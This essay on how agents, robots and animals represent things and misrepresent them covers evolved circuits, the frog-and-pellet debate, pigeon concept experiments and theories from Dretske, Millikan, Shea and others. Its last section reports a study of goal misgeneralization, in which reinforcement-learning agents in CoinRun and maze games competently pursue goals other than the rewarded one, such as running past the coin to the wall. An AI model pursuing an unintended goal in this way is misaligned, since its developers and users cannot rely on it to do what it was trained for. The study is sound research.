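He found no sign that any combination of interneurons stands for width either, even though width largely determines what the agent does. This doesn't prove that no such combination exists, because five neurons changing over time can form a great many patterns, and he did not claim to have tried them all.

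The case for a detector is stronger in Fitzpatrick's agent. He gave one sensor at a time the input it would get from the opposite shape, while the rest received the original. Only two of the seven sensors mattered much for telling the shapes apart. These two were active at separate times with a circle and at overlapping times with a diamond. By artificially changing the length of the gap, he could shift the agent's behaviour from attraction to avoidance. During the sensitive period, the activity of the two interneurons he had perturbed varies with the object's width and determines the response. That fits the definition of a detector, though an odd one that works only briefly and uses different neurons when the object starts on the other side.

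Fitzpatrick thought that "representation" was too strong a word for this. He preferred *bifurcation*, a mathematical term for a point where a small difference determines which of two paths a changing system takes. Beer took much the same view of his own agent. He described its mistakes as a loss of coordination with the object, like a juggler mistiming a throw, and saw no need to say that it had misrepresented a circle as a diamond.

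Another agent that Fitzpatrick evolved did have a neuron that went high for diamonds and low for circles. He held that even this wouldn't show that the agent uses a representation, because a representation has to be *for* someone or something, and he could not find a satisfying candidate inside the agent. The requirement is reasonable, but a simple mechanism can be the user. PAVLOV's planner used the labels "wall" and "opening", and it was only a table of probabilities with rules for updating it.

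### Harvey's formula

Inman Harvey, who evolved robot controllers at the University of Sussex, turned the requirement that a representation have a user into a test. In *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992), he says that anyone who talks of representation should be able to fill in all four places in the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S". For example, a programmer (Q) might use the variable name "pop_size" (P) to represent the size of a population (R) to other people who read her program (S).

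In a neural network, Q and S have to be parts of the network, and somebody has to say where each part begins and ends. Harvey concluded that internal representations make sense only relative to an observer's way of dividing the network.

A robot with two rays and four units shows why. Unit A is on when something blocks the left ray, and unit B when something blocks the right ray. Unit C turns the robot left when A is on and B is off, and unit D turns it right when B is on and A is off.

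| Object | A | B | C | D | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | off | off | off | off | stays |
| Narrow, on the left | on | off | on | off | turns left |
| Narrow, on the right | off | on | off | on | turns right |
| Wide, blocking both rays | on | on | off | off | stays |

One observer divides the network into a sensing part (A and B) and a steering part (C and D). Four connections link the two parts. In Harvey's formula, the sensing part uses the pattern "A and B both on" to represent a wide object to the steering part.

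Another observer divides the same network into a left half (A and C) and a right half (B and D). Only two connections link the halves, from A to D and from B to C. Each connection's signal represents to the receiving half that something is blocking the sending half's ray. Neither signal alone represents a wide object, and A's signal to C stays within the left half, so it isn't a message. The two observers agree about how the network is wired but disagree about whether it represents wide objects.

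Harvey considered the suggestion that a division is more natural if it has many connections within each part and few between parts. This standard would favour the left and right halves here. But he pointed out that people most often divide networks into layers, like the sensing and steering parts, and that layers usually fail this standard.

### Some divisions work better than others

How an observer divides the network into parts doesn't affect what happens when someone changes a unit. If an engineer switches on A and B by hand in an empty room, the robot stays where it is, because C and D are off whether A and B are both on or both off. No part of the network uses the difference between a wide object and no object. The claim that the sensing part represents wide objects *to* the steering part is therefore unsupported, even if one accepts the division between those parts. If the engineer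 switches on A alone, the robot turns left as it would for a real object. Both observers can predict this, so it doesn't matter much whose division is used.

In other networks, the choice of division does affect what an observer can predict. For example, someone who classed the lamp robot's wall unit as equipment for approaching lamps would not expect a new threshold to change how the robot parks.

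Harvey's own group found a better division in this way. In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) evolved two robots to stay near the centre of a round arena. The robots behaved similarly, but their networks were very different. In one of them, a unit the researchers had assigned to a whisker passed on signals from an eye. They discovered this by recording the units at work and leaving out those that played no part in vision. They then dropped their original labels and redrew the network.

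In a later chapter, *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey repeats the formula and warns engineers against labelling an infrared sensor's output "distance-to-wall", since the voltage also depends on the surrounding light and the surface material. The lamp robot's trouble with dark walls supports his warning. But like Clancey's, it is worth giving only if some labels fit better than others.

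Harvey could accept most of this. In 1992 he wrote that whether talk of representation is useful for a given network is a matter for experiment, and he expected that some networks would have no helpful division. He would still say that the representations are relative to the division. But if one division predicts effects that another misses, and does so for anybody who tries it, the observer has only proposed the division, as someone must propose any hypothesis.

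A good division doesn't by itself make the signals that cross it representations. Beer's account of interneurons 12 and 9 correctly predicted what would happen when he blocked the connection between them, without mentioning what either stood for. He argued that a result like this shows at most that the connection plays a part in the dynamics. There would be better evidence that a state represents width if giving it the value it normally has for a wide object made the agent treat a narrow object as wide. Fitzpatrick's kicks come close to this, but he kicked the neurons when the agent was so finely balanced that a small push might have changed its behavior whatever their activity stood for. Researchers have since made more precise interventions on a network trained on Othello moves.

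### Tasks that seem to need representation

Catching circles may also be a poor task in which to look for representations. In *Doing without representing*, Clark and Toribio (1994) argued that some problems are "representation-hungry" because the agent's surroundings aren't enough to guide it. The relevant thing may be absent, as when a woman packs for a country she has not reached yet. Or the relevant property may be abstract, as when she picks out everything in the house that belongs to her sister, though those things may have nothing in common that anyone could see or feel.

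Beer's task doesn't seem representation-hungry in either sense. The object is present for as long as the agent needs to respond to it. Its width is abstract only in the weak sense that very different shapes can share it and no single ray measures it. The agent can still detect differences in width by sweeping its rays across the object. Clark and Toribio would therefore not expect this agent to need a representation, and Beer's failure to find one doesn't count against their argument.

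Beer admitted some truth in this objection but replied that the object alone doesn't determine what the agent does, because the same signals can lead to different movements depending on the state of its neurons. He added that an agent needs only internal state to act in ways that its present surroundings don't dictate. His group, he said, was extending the work to tasks involving short-term memory.

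The wider dispute over representation continues. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin (2026) writes that opponents of representation have tried to meet the challenge in several ways without convincing the other side, and he proposes a different approach.

A harder version of Beer's task would hide the object behind a screen halfway through its fall. An agent that still moved under circles and away from diamonds would have to retain some effect of what its rays had detected earlier. Beer is right that internal state alone would not make this a representation, since the metal strip in a thermostat also stays bent for a while after someone takes a lamp away. The case for representation would be stronger if the same state could guide the agent to the hidden circle from any position an experimenter pushed the agent to. If someone swapped the circle for a diamond behind the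 screen, the agent should then still move under the hidden object and catch the diamond.

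## A frog that snaps at pellets

When Beer's agent caught a wide diamond, Beer saw no need to say that it had mistaken the diamond for a circle. Philosophers have argued over a similar question for decades, mostly using the example of a frog. A frog darts out its tongue at a passing fly, and also at a small dark pellet that someone flicks past it. The frog may have mistaken the pellet for a fly, it may have mistaken it for food, or it may have been right that something small, dark and moving went by.

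Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and whether the frog made a mistake depends on what that state is about.

| What the frog snaps at | If the content is "fly" | If the content is "food" | If the content is "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | right | right | right |
| Small edible beetle | wrong | right | right |
| Pellet | wrong | wrong | right |
| Experimenter's hand | wrong | wrong | wrong |

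The case in the last row does happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a frog with damage to part of its brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand, and even its own limbs.

### Why covariation leaves no room for error

The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a woman glimpses some crumpled paper blowing down the street and mistakes it for a cat. Cats also cause this state in her, so on the simple theory the state is about cats or crumpled paper, and she was right. Every apparent mistake adds its cause to the content and so stops being a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

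On this theory, the frog's state means "fly or pellet", so the frog isn't wrong when it snaps at a pellet. The lamp robot can't be wrong either. Its unit also fires when there is a bright lamp on open floor, so the unit stands for "a light near a wall, or a bright enough light anywhere".

Most attempts to repair the theory appeal to functions. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping it. If a state in the frog has the function of standing for flies, it can also fail, by occurring when there is no fly. The difficulty is explaining how a state gets such a function, and which one it has, without relying on what an observer thinks the frog is looking at.

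### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske started from what he called *indication*. A state indicates a condition if, in the right background circumstances, the state never occurs without the condition. In most neighbourhoods, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If people began making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels set them off, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication can't be false on this definition, because a state that can occur without the condition doesn't indicate it.

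A state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do it. Suppose an animal has a state that indicates food nearby but doesn't yet affect what the animal does. Reaching out when food is there brings a reward, and conditioning links the state to the reaching. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises Dretske's account, the state comes to cause the reaching because it indicates food, and indicating food becomes its function. If the state later occurs with no food around, it fails to perform that function, and the animal is wrong about there being food.

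Dretske found a problem with this in some ocean bacteria that can't survive in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, the bacteria have made a fatal mistake. But the magnets could equally well have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The bacteria can detect the sediment only through the field, so whatever indicates the sediment also indicates the field.

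In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature has determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. If an animal can learn to recognise food by smell, then by sound, and then by other signs, its internal state can't stand for any fixed list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is finite. The requirement also seems to rule out innate perception, which may include the frog's. Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

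The trainer adjusted the weights of the lamp robot's unit so that, in the training room, it fired only beside a lamp near a wall. Dretske could say that the unit's function is to indicate a light near a wall, and that the robot is wrong when it drives to a bright lamp on open floor. But in the training room, the firing indicated just as reliably that the two sensor readings had a high enough total. If indicating that is the unit's function, the robot was not mistaken about the lamp on open floor. Training can only change two weights, so the robot can't learn to find walls by touch or by echo, and it doesn't meet the 1986 requirement that would have excluded this interpretation.

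The robot also fits Dretske's account imperfectly. In that account, a state that already indicates something gains control of a movement. The robot's unit controlled the wheels from the start, and training changed what made it fire. The two sensor readings fit better, because they already correlated with lamps and walls before training gave them any influence on the wheels. On open floor, one reading accurately registered a bright lamp and the other accurately registered no wall, so on this version the robot got its surroundings right even though it drove to the wrong place.

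More generally, indication may be too strict a requirement. Fodor pointed out that if a state must never occur without its condition during learning, few states in nature may qualify. The training room meets this standard only because someone made all its lamps equally bright. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, although he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

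### Millikan on what past users needed

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looked at how creatures use a state rather than at what triggers it. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. As *Teleosemantics* explains, they run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. On Millikan's account, a call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive. In her terms, the monkey that gives the call is the *producer* and the monkeys that respond are the *consumers*.

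In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the system that catches prey. To find the content, Millikan asks what had to be in front of ancestral frogs when snapping helped this second system survive and spread. The answer is food, so the state means that there is food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Ancestral frogs could have snapped at many inedible things, as long as they caught food often enough to benefit, so Millikan doesn't need the perfect reliability that Dretske's definition requires.

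The lamp robot has no ancestors, but it has a training history. The drives that satisfied the trainer all ended at a lamp near a wall. If that history takes the place of natural selection, the unit's firing means "light near a wall", and the robot is wrong about the bright lamp. But the trainer raised the weights after failures and otherwise left them alone, whereas natural selection spreads successful traits through a population. Justin Garson argues that keeping some things and changing others can count as selection even when nothing reproduces, which would help Millikan here.

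The frog's ancestors also got a meal from snapping, while the robot got nothing from lights near walls. Suppose the trainer puts a charging point under every lamp near a wall and keeps only the robots that recharge. Past drives then succeeded only when they led to power, so Millikan's method gives the content "power here". The robot would still be wrong about a bright lamp on open floor with no charger. It would also be wrong about a lamp beside a white wall if someone had unplugged the charger, even though that lamp is a light near a wall. An observer who said the robot had learned "light near a wall" would have named the wrong content, even if the robot had the same wiring and weights as the original one.

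Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how odd such results can be. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an internal state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, because past climbs helped the kimu survive only when that was true. Pietroski thinks it means red, because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and will eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among snorf.

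Millikan accepts the result and says that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could hardly represent something as food, since it can't see whether something is nutritious. This is a fair reply about food, but the kimu's walk to the flag is much easier to understand if they are looking for red.

Her theory may also assign contents that are too specific. An infected fly, or a fly with a crow standing beside it, would have done the ancestral frog no good either, so one could argue that on her theory the state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

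### "Fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing"

Fodor thought that the function of the frog's state could never settle what it means. If flies and small dark moving things always went together where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. An observer could describe the function either way, and the state's meaning would depend on which description they chose.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and thump, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so thumping isn't the heart's function. This rules out side effects, but it doesn't choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing", because ancestral frogs got fed *by* responding to small dark moving things, so both mattered. Karen Neander pointed out that functions usually come in such chains. A gene might change the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so that its blood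 takes up more oxygen and it can graze higher up, where the pasture is richer. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread.

Neander thinks the frog's state represents a "small dark moving thing". A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but it has never been sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured that sensitivity. On her account, the frog represents the pellet correctly, but a brain-damaged frog misrepresents the experimenter's hand. The visual system also responds to the pattern of light on the frog's retina, so she has to explain why the state isn't about that pattern. She answers that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

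If training can replace natural selection here too, the lamp robot probably made no mistake by her standard. Its unit can't distinguish a lamp near a wall from a bright enough lamp alone, just as the frog can't distinguish food from a pellet. The unit responds to the total light and reflection around the robot, and there was enough to trigger it.

Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog's state represents "small dark moving food", which includes everything that helped the frog's ancestors and makes snapping at the pellet a mistake again. One could also say that the state has no single content, but few people want to. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same reluctance about neurons that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People disagree about which it is, but they resist the idea that nothing settles it, partly because many states in human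 perception might then lack determinate content too.

Neander and Millikan are partly trying to explain different things. Neander wants contents that fit the science of vision, in which a brain first registers visible features and works out hidden properties later. Millikan wants to explain why snapping was useful to frogs in the first place. Perhaps no single content can serve both purposes.

### Shea's task functions

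Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks what talk of content explains, and answers that correct representation explains why a system succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. This requires a standard of success, which he calls a *task function*. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances.
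- Natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the organism has stabilised the outcome, or someone designed the system to produce it.

His example is a simple robot that moves along a line towards a charging point. One internal value, t, matches the charger's position, and another, r, tracks the robot's own. The robot subtracts r from t, and the difference sets the speed of its wheels. If the charger is 10 metres along the line and the robot is at 4, the difference is 6, so the robot drives forward until r reaches 10 and the difference is 0. If someone carries it to 13, the difference is −3 and it drives back.

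The robot can also learn where the charger is. In one version, t changes at random until the robot happens to recharge, and then stays fixed. Reaching the charger is now a task function, because the robot does it robustly and feedback has stabilised it. If a fault makes r read 3 metres too high, the robot stops at 7 metres and its battery runs down. Shea would say the robot failed because r misrepresented the robot's position. If an earthquake had thrown the same parts together, the machine would stop in the same places, but it would not yet have a task to fail at.

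The lamp robot also learned from feedback, although its feedback came from a trainer. Shea notes that when a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to make the behaviour last, but only getting the grape does so directly. Similarly, the trainer's corrections depended on whether the robot went to lamps near walls, and the sensor readings mattered only because they helped it do this. So the robot's task was plausibly to reach lamps near walls, and its unit helped because in that room it fired only beside a wall. On open floor, the unit fired where there was no wall, and this misrepresentation explains why the robot failed.

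Talk of representation doesn't explain much more about the lamp robot than the engineer could explain with arithmetic. Shea admits that it adds little even for his charging robot, which can at least reach its goal from either side and recover when someone moves it. The lamp robot's success is less robust, since a dim lamp or a dark wall can prevent it.

### Egan's explanatory gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that facts about a system's history or wiring determine a single content. In her view, a theory of vision, for example, must specify the mathematical function that some mechanism computes. Researchers also describe the mechanism's states as being about edges, prey, or other things in the animal's surroundings. For Egan, this description is a *gloss* that they add to show how computing the function helps the animal do whatever they are trying to explain.

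The lamp robot's unit computed its sum correctly when the robot drove to the bright lamp on open floor. "Light near a wall" is a good gloss for explaining the robot's success in the training room, but it makes the drive to that lamp a mistake. Someone explaining why several such robots have gathered around a floodlight might prefer "plenty of light and reflection", which makes their response correct. Egan could say the same about the frog, with "food" as the gloss for an ecologist and "small dark moving thing" for someone recording from its retina.

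Egan's view explains why the argument about the frog has gone on for so long. It is also less permissive than it may appear, because most glosses, such as "Tuesday", would explain nothing about the frog. The facts that make "food" a useful gloss, such as what frogs eat and what happens when they snap, are mostly the ones Millikan and Shea use to fix the content. Shea would say those facts give the state its content whether or not anyone wants an explanation, while Egan would say they only limit which glosses are worth using. Further observation of the frog seems unlikely to settle this, since both sides can accept the same predictions.

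### Bickhard on errors a system can detect

A frog that has swallowed a pellet may never discover its mistake. The philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that an error only an outsider could find isn't enough for representation. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, he considers a scientist who notices that a pattern of activity in a frog's brain goes along with a pattern of light, and concludes that the activity represents the light. The scientist can see both, but the frog has only the activity, and nothing in it links that activity to light. Bickhard also says that correspondences are easy to find, because every lawful regularity in the universe supplies more of them.

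Bickhard, in *Robots and Representations*, describes how to build a robot that could detect its own errors:

1. The robot stores a pointer to one of its subsystems, such as the one that drives it to a lamp.
2. It stores another pointer to the internal state in which that subsystem should finish.
3. It runs the subsystem.
4. If the subsystem finishes in a different state, the robot registers the mismatch and can use it to learn.

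The pointers are only addresses in memory and don't have to represent anything, so Bickhard hasn't assumed representation in order to explain it. By setting up the pointers, the robot in effect anticipates that its surroundings will lead it to a certain state, and that anticipation can be false. Such anticipations also help in choosing what to do. A frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk could compare the likely results of snapping and of jumping into the water.

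By this standard, the lamp robot made no error of its own at the bright lamp, because it predicted nothing and so couldn't detect that anything was missing, though its trainer would have noticed. An engineer could change this by making the robot predict a strong infrared reading on arrival. On open floor the reading would be 0, and the robot could register the mismatch and move on. Verschure's second controller, which learned from the difference between predicted and actual readings, already did something similar. The new robot's error would be about what happens when it drives to the lamp, not about walls, since a white box beside the lamp would match its prediction just as well.

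The frog could be wrong about the pellet in a similar way, if snapping normally leads to a state of having eaten and snapping at the pellet doesn't. The content would then be close to Millikan's "food", but it would depend on what this frog expects rather than on its ancestors.

Bickhard complains that for Dretske, Millikan and others, error exists only from the point of view of an observer, a user or a designer. This seems unfair to Millikan. Ancestral frogs needed food when they snapped, regardless of anyone's point of view, and a frog that fills up on pellets starves whether or not a biologist is present. Her account does allow errors that the frog can't detect, but objecting to that is different from claiming that the errors depend on an observer.

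Some errors may also be undetectable in practice. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that nothing is coloured. If so, our experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. She argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. Such errors are awkward for Bickhard too, because an animal that knew no physics could never discover them, however it tested its surroundings. He might reply that the animal represents only what it can do with the things it sees, and so isn't wrong about their colour.

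### Does error need a living body?

Some researchers think that a robot with Bickhard's pointers would still have no errors of its own, because an engineer decided what it should expect. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, look to living things for the source of standards that a system can fail to meet. A cell's membrane pumps chemicals in and out, the pumping keeps up the reactions inside the cell, and those reactions rebuild the membrane. If the pumping fails, the cell falls apart. On their account, a process has a function when it helps to maintain the system it belongs to, and it *must* go a certain way when the rest of the system depends on it. Whether the pumping goes well or badly is therefore determined by its effect on the cell, regardless of what an observer thinks.

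Barandiaran and Moreno contrast this with a thermostat. An engineer sets it to 23 degrees, but the thermostat stays the same whether the room reaches 23 degrees or freezes. Detecting and correcting deviations isn't enough to give a system standards of its own. An animal might hold its temperature steady at 42 degrees even though this harms it. It would be meeting its internal target but regulating itself badly by the standard of staying alive, which for them is the standard that counts.

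This argument still applies if the lamp robot has a charging point. If the robot drives to the wrong lamp and its battery runs flat, it stays intact until someone plugs it in, whereas a bacterium that swims away from sugar for too long can't wait for help.

In *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) reach a similar conclusion from the work of Jakob von Uexküll, a biologist who studied how the world appears to different animals. His best-known example is a tick waiting on a branch. It lets go when it detects butyric acid from a mammal's skin, crawls about when it touches hair, and bores in when it feels warmth. The tick's world consists of little more than these signals, and each has a meaning for the tick because of what the tick needs to do.

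Engineers have built a robot that follows the song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does. Ziemke and Sharkey point out that nobody thinks the robot follows the song to mate. The song matters to the female because finding its source is part of her "life-task". The robot has no such task, and only its designer or an observer can say whether it succeeded. They accept that robots can learn and can organise parts of their own control systems, but a person still starts the process, decides what it is for and judges the result.

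But the cricket is a difficult example for a view based on self-maintenance. Mating doesn't help a female cricket stay alive, and walking across open ground towards a song may well get her eaten. Ziemke and Sharkey say that the behaviour is meaningful for the cricket "or its species", but a species isn't a self-maintaining body as a cell is. The case fits Millikan's account, since past females who found a male left descendants.

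Shea's theory supports a broader reply, that learning or design can set a standard even when survival plays no part. A rat can learn to press a lever that sends a current into the reward centres of its brain. This does nothing for its survival or its offspring, but pressing the lever has become one of its task functions, and the rat can be wrong about where the lever is. Shea also imagines a robot designed to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. It can fail by going to the wrong place, even though this failure prevents its destruction.

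Defenders of the organism-based view could answer that the rat is alive and that its reward system evolved because it usually helped rats survive. They could add that the exploding robot gets its task from a person. Shea concedes the point about design, because a designer's intentions already have content, so a designed function can't explain where content comes from. He treats learning differently, but the lamp robot is a hard case because its learning depended entirely on a trainer who had a goal in mind.

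I don't think the trainer's involvement settles it, because a shepherd also decides what counts as a mistake for a sheepdog.

The dog can still be wrong about where the sheep are, and the mistake is at least partly its own. But the dog also wants its supper and the shepherd's approval, and would still want them if the shepherd retired. The lamp robot has no such wants, so its mistake at the bright lamp can be a real failure at what it learned to do without being bad for the robot.

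In *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, Ziemke (2002) considers a much more capable machine, a robot child that learns the names of a family and its dog and, without its owners knowing, picks up new phrases from the neighbours' children. This makes it hard to say that its words have meaning only for the people who bought it. Ziemke quotes Jordan Zlatev, who sees "no good reason to assume that intentionality is an exclusively biological property". He still denies that the words would mean anything to the robot itself, partly because its body and software aren't integrated the way a living body is. He doesn't rule out artificial minds, but thinks a more natural way to build one would be to start with an artificial system that creates and maintains itself.

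## Pigeons, a game-playing agent and robot arms in new situations

Nobody can tell from a pigeon's neural wiring what it has learned, so psychologists infer it from how the pigeon responds to what they show it. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained five racing pigeons to peck a key when a colour slide showed a person. They had more than 1,200 slides and used about 80 in each session, roughly half of which showed at least one person. Pecking at a slide with a person sometimes brought food, and pecking at the others didn't. The people varied in age, clothing and posture, and some were far away or partly hidden.

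Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later wrote that the pigeons learned this quickly and well. The pigeons also pecked correctly at slides they had never seen. Pigeons can remember a great many pictures, but one that had only memorised which slides brought food would have had to guess at new ones.

The pigeons could still have sorted the new slides by some simpler feature that usually comes with people, such as skin colour or man-made objects. Herrnstein and Loveland found that a slide's overall colours didn't reveal whether it showed a person. Researchers later repeated the experiment with four pigeons and 80 photographs, and looked harder for such features. Two of the birds got food for pecking at pictures with people, and the other two for pecking at pictures without. All four did better than chance on new colour pictures, but only the two rewarded for choosing pictures with people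 did so on new greyscale ones.

The researchers then cut each picture into 256 small squares and shuffled them. The inner part of a face covered about nine squares on average, so hardly anything that looked like a face or a hand survived. The pigeons could still sort shuffled versions of pictures they knew, probably because they recognised small scraps, such as a patch of a particular colour. They did much worse with shuffled versions of pictures they had never seen.

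Finally, the researchers pasted people onto backgrounds from pictures that had contained nobody, so that the person and the familiar background pointed to opposite ways of sorting the picture. The two birds that had got food for pictures with people gave more weight to the person, but the other two did not. During training, all four had seemed to learn to tell pictures with people from pictures without them.

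### Morgan's canon

Psychologists often choose between such explanations using *Morgan's canon*, a rule from C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 textbook of comparative psychology. Under this rule, an animal's action should not be explained by a higher mental capacity if a lower one is enough. A pigeon should therefore not be credited with a concept of a person if patches of colour and remembered fragments could account for its pecks. Morgan later added that the higher explanation is acceptable if there is independent evidence that the animal has the capacity, but textbooks tend to quote the rule without this qualification.

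The canon is harder to apply than it looks, because it ranks capacities without considering how much an animal has to store. A pigeon that remembers parts of several hundred slides is using a lower capacity than one with a general category, but it needs much more memory. It isn't obvious which explanation is simpler. Large neural networks raise the same difficulty, because they have plenty of room for memorising. The canon is only a guide to what to assume until someone finds a test that separates the explanations, as the test with pasted pictures did.

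### Recognising a dead ant

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, asked what kind of test would support ascribing a concept to an animal. They started from the 1976 experiments, in which pigeons learned to pick out pictures of trees, of water or of a person. The birds recognised distant trees and rejected near misses such as celery and a vine climbing a wall. Allen and Hauser accepted these results and did not deny that pigeons might have concepts, but they pointed out that a person could learn to sort distributors from other engine parts by shape without knowing that a distributor sends current to the spark plugs. In their terms, this person can recognise distributors but can't recognise anything *as* a distributor.

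Harvester ants carry dead nestmates out to a refuse pile. They respond to a few chemicals that a corpse gives off as it decomposes, and if someone dabs one of these, oleic acid, on a live ant, its nestmates treat it as a corpse too. In the ants' normal surroundings, the ants that smell of oleic acid are the dead ones. Allen and Hauser therefore say that ants recognise dead nestmates, but not that they recognise them as dead. Similarly, in the lamp robot's training room, the lamps that made its unit fire were the ones near walls.

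People can be wrong about death too, for instance when a drug makes someone look dead. But they use many signs of death, and they change their minds about which signs to trust. Since the arrival of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, a missing pulse no longer settles that someone has died, though it still counts as evidence. Allen and Hauser turned this into two tests for an animal:

1. It can take in information about something in several ways and use it in a range of situations.
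2. It can change what it treats as evidence for that thing.

They suggested a thought experiment that applies the first test to vervet monkeys. When a vervet mother hears her infant's distress call, she looks towards it. Suppose an infant has died, and a hidden speaker plays a recording of its call. If the mother looks towards the speaker, this gives no evidence that she has a concept of death. If she starts searching, she may think that the infant is nearby, or the call may have startled her. If she saw the infant die and now ignores the call, she may be using what she saw to change her response to what she hears, or she may not have noticed the call.

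Allen and Hauser admit that behaviour may not show *which* concept an animal has, because two different concepts can lead to the same response. They think it can still show that the animal has some concept. *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* offers other criteria for separating conceptual representations from simpler ones and from ones that amount to whole propositions. By those criteria, there is a reasonable case that grey parrots and apes use conceptual representations.

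Allen and Hauser meant their tests for concepts like death or tree and set aside concepts like red and square, which are closer to what an animal senses. "Light near a wall" may belong with red and square, so it would be unfair to expect the lamp robot to do what they hoped a vervet mother could do. Still, the robot's only sign of a wall is the infrared reading, and it has no way to stop relying on that reading.

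### An agent that ran past the coin

An obvious control for the vervet test would be to take live infants away from their mothers, but Allen and Hauser thought most such controls were ethically unacceptable. Moving a coin in a video game raises no such problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

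A neural network played the game from the pixels on the screen. It learned by *reinforcement*, meaning training made moves more likely if they had led to reward. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. A program generated many different levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising one series of jumps. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

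After training, the agent reliably reached the coin, and an observer would have said it was looking for coins. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, handling the obstacles competently.

The agent did pick up some coins, but so would an agent that couldn't see them, because some coins lie on its route. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels, which beat the baseline by only 3.63 per cent. This small advantage could have come from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The coin therefore seems to have made little or no difference to where these agents went.

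Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to use them for a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or otherwise does nothing sensible.

To make the contrast exact, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some goal R:

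p_agent(τ) = Σ (probability of τ if the goal is R) × (prior probability of R)

The sum is over all the goals considered. In the other explanation, the path is the output of a device that follows a fixed rule, and p_device(τ) is the same kind of sum over possible rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent(τ) is, on average, larger than p_device(τ).

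They calculated the probability that an agent with a goal had produced a given path on a small grid, where the goal could be any accessible square. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the place where the goal had been during training. It was 0.0674 for a path from a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started from a different square.

This is close to a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance, since a system counts as having a goal when assuming one predicts its path better than the alternative does. Like Dennett's test, it is about a pattern in behaviour and doesn't settle whether any state inside the agent represents the goal. Langosco and colleagues also say that sensible prior probabilities for the goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in environments much bigger than a small grid.

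### Right, walls and yellow gems

In CoinRun, the agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested which it had learned by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

During training, another part of the system, called the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come, and the part that chooses the moves learns from these estimates. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall and fell once the agent had gone through. Adding a coin to the picture made no discernible difference to the estimate. So the critic's estimates depended on where the agent was, while the moves followed a direction, although both came from the same training with the same coins.

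In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Every target in training had been both yellow and a line, so we can't tell from the training whether choosing the gem was a mistake. Langosco and colleagues therefore say only that the goal misgeneralized if the agent was meant to collect lines.

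They also trained an agent that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. The game shows a player's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect those.

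### Moving the coin during training

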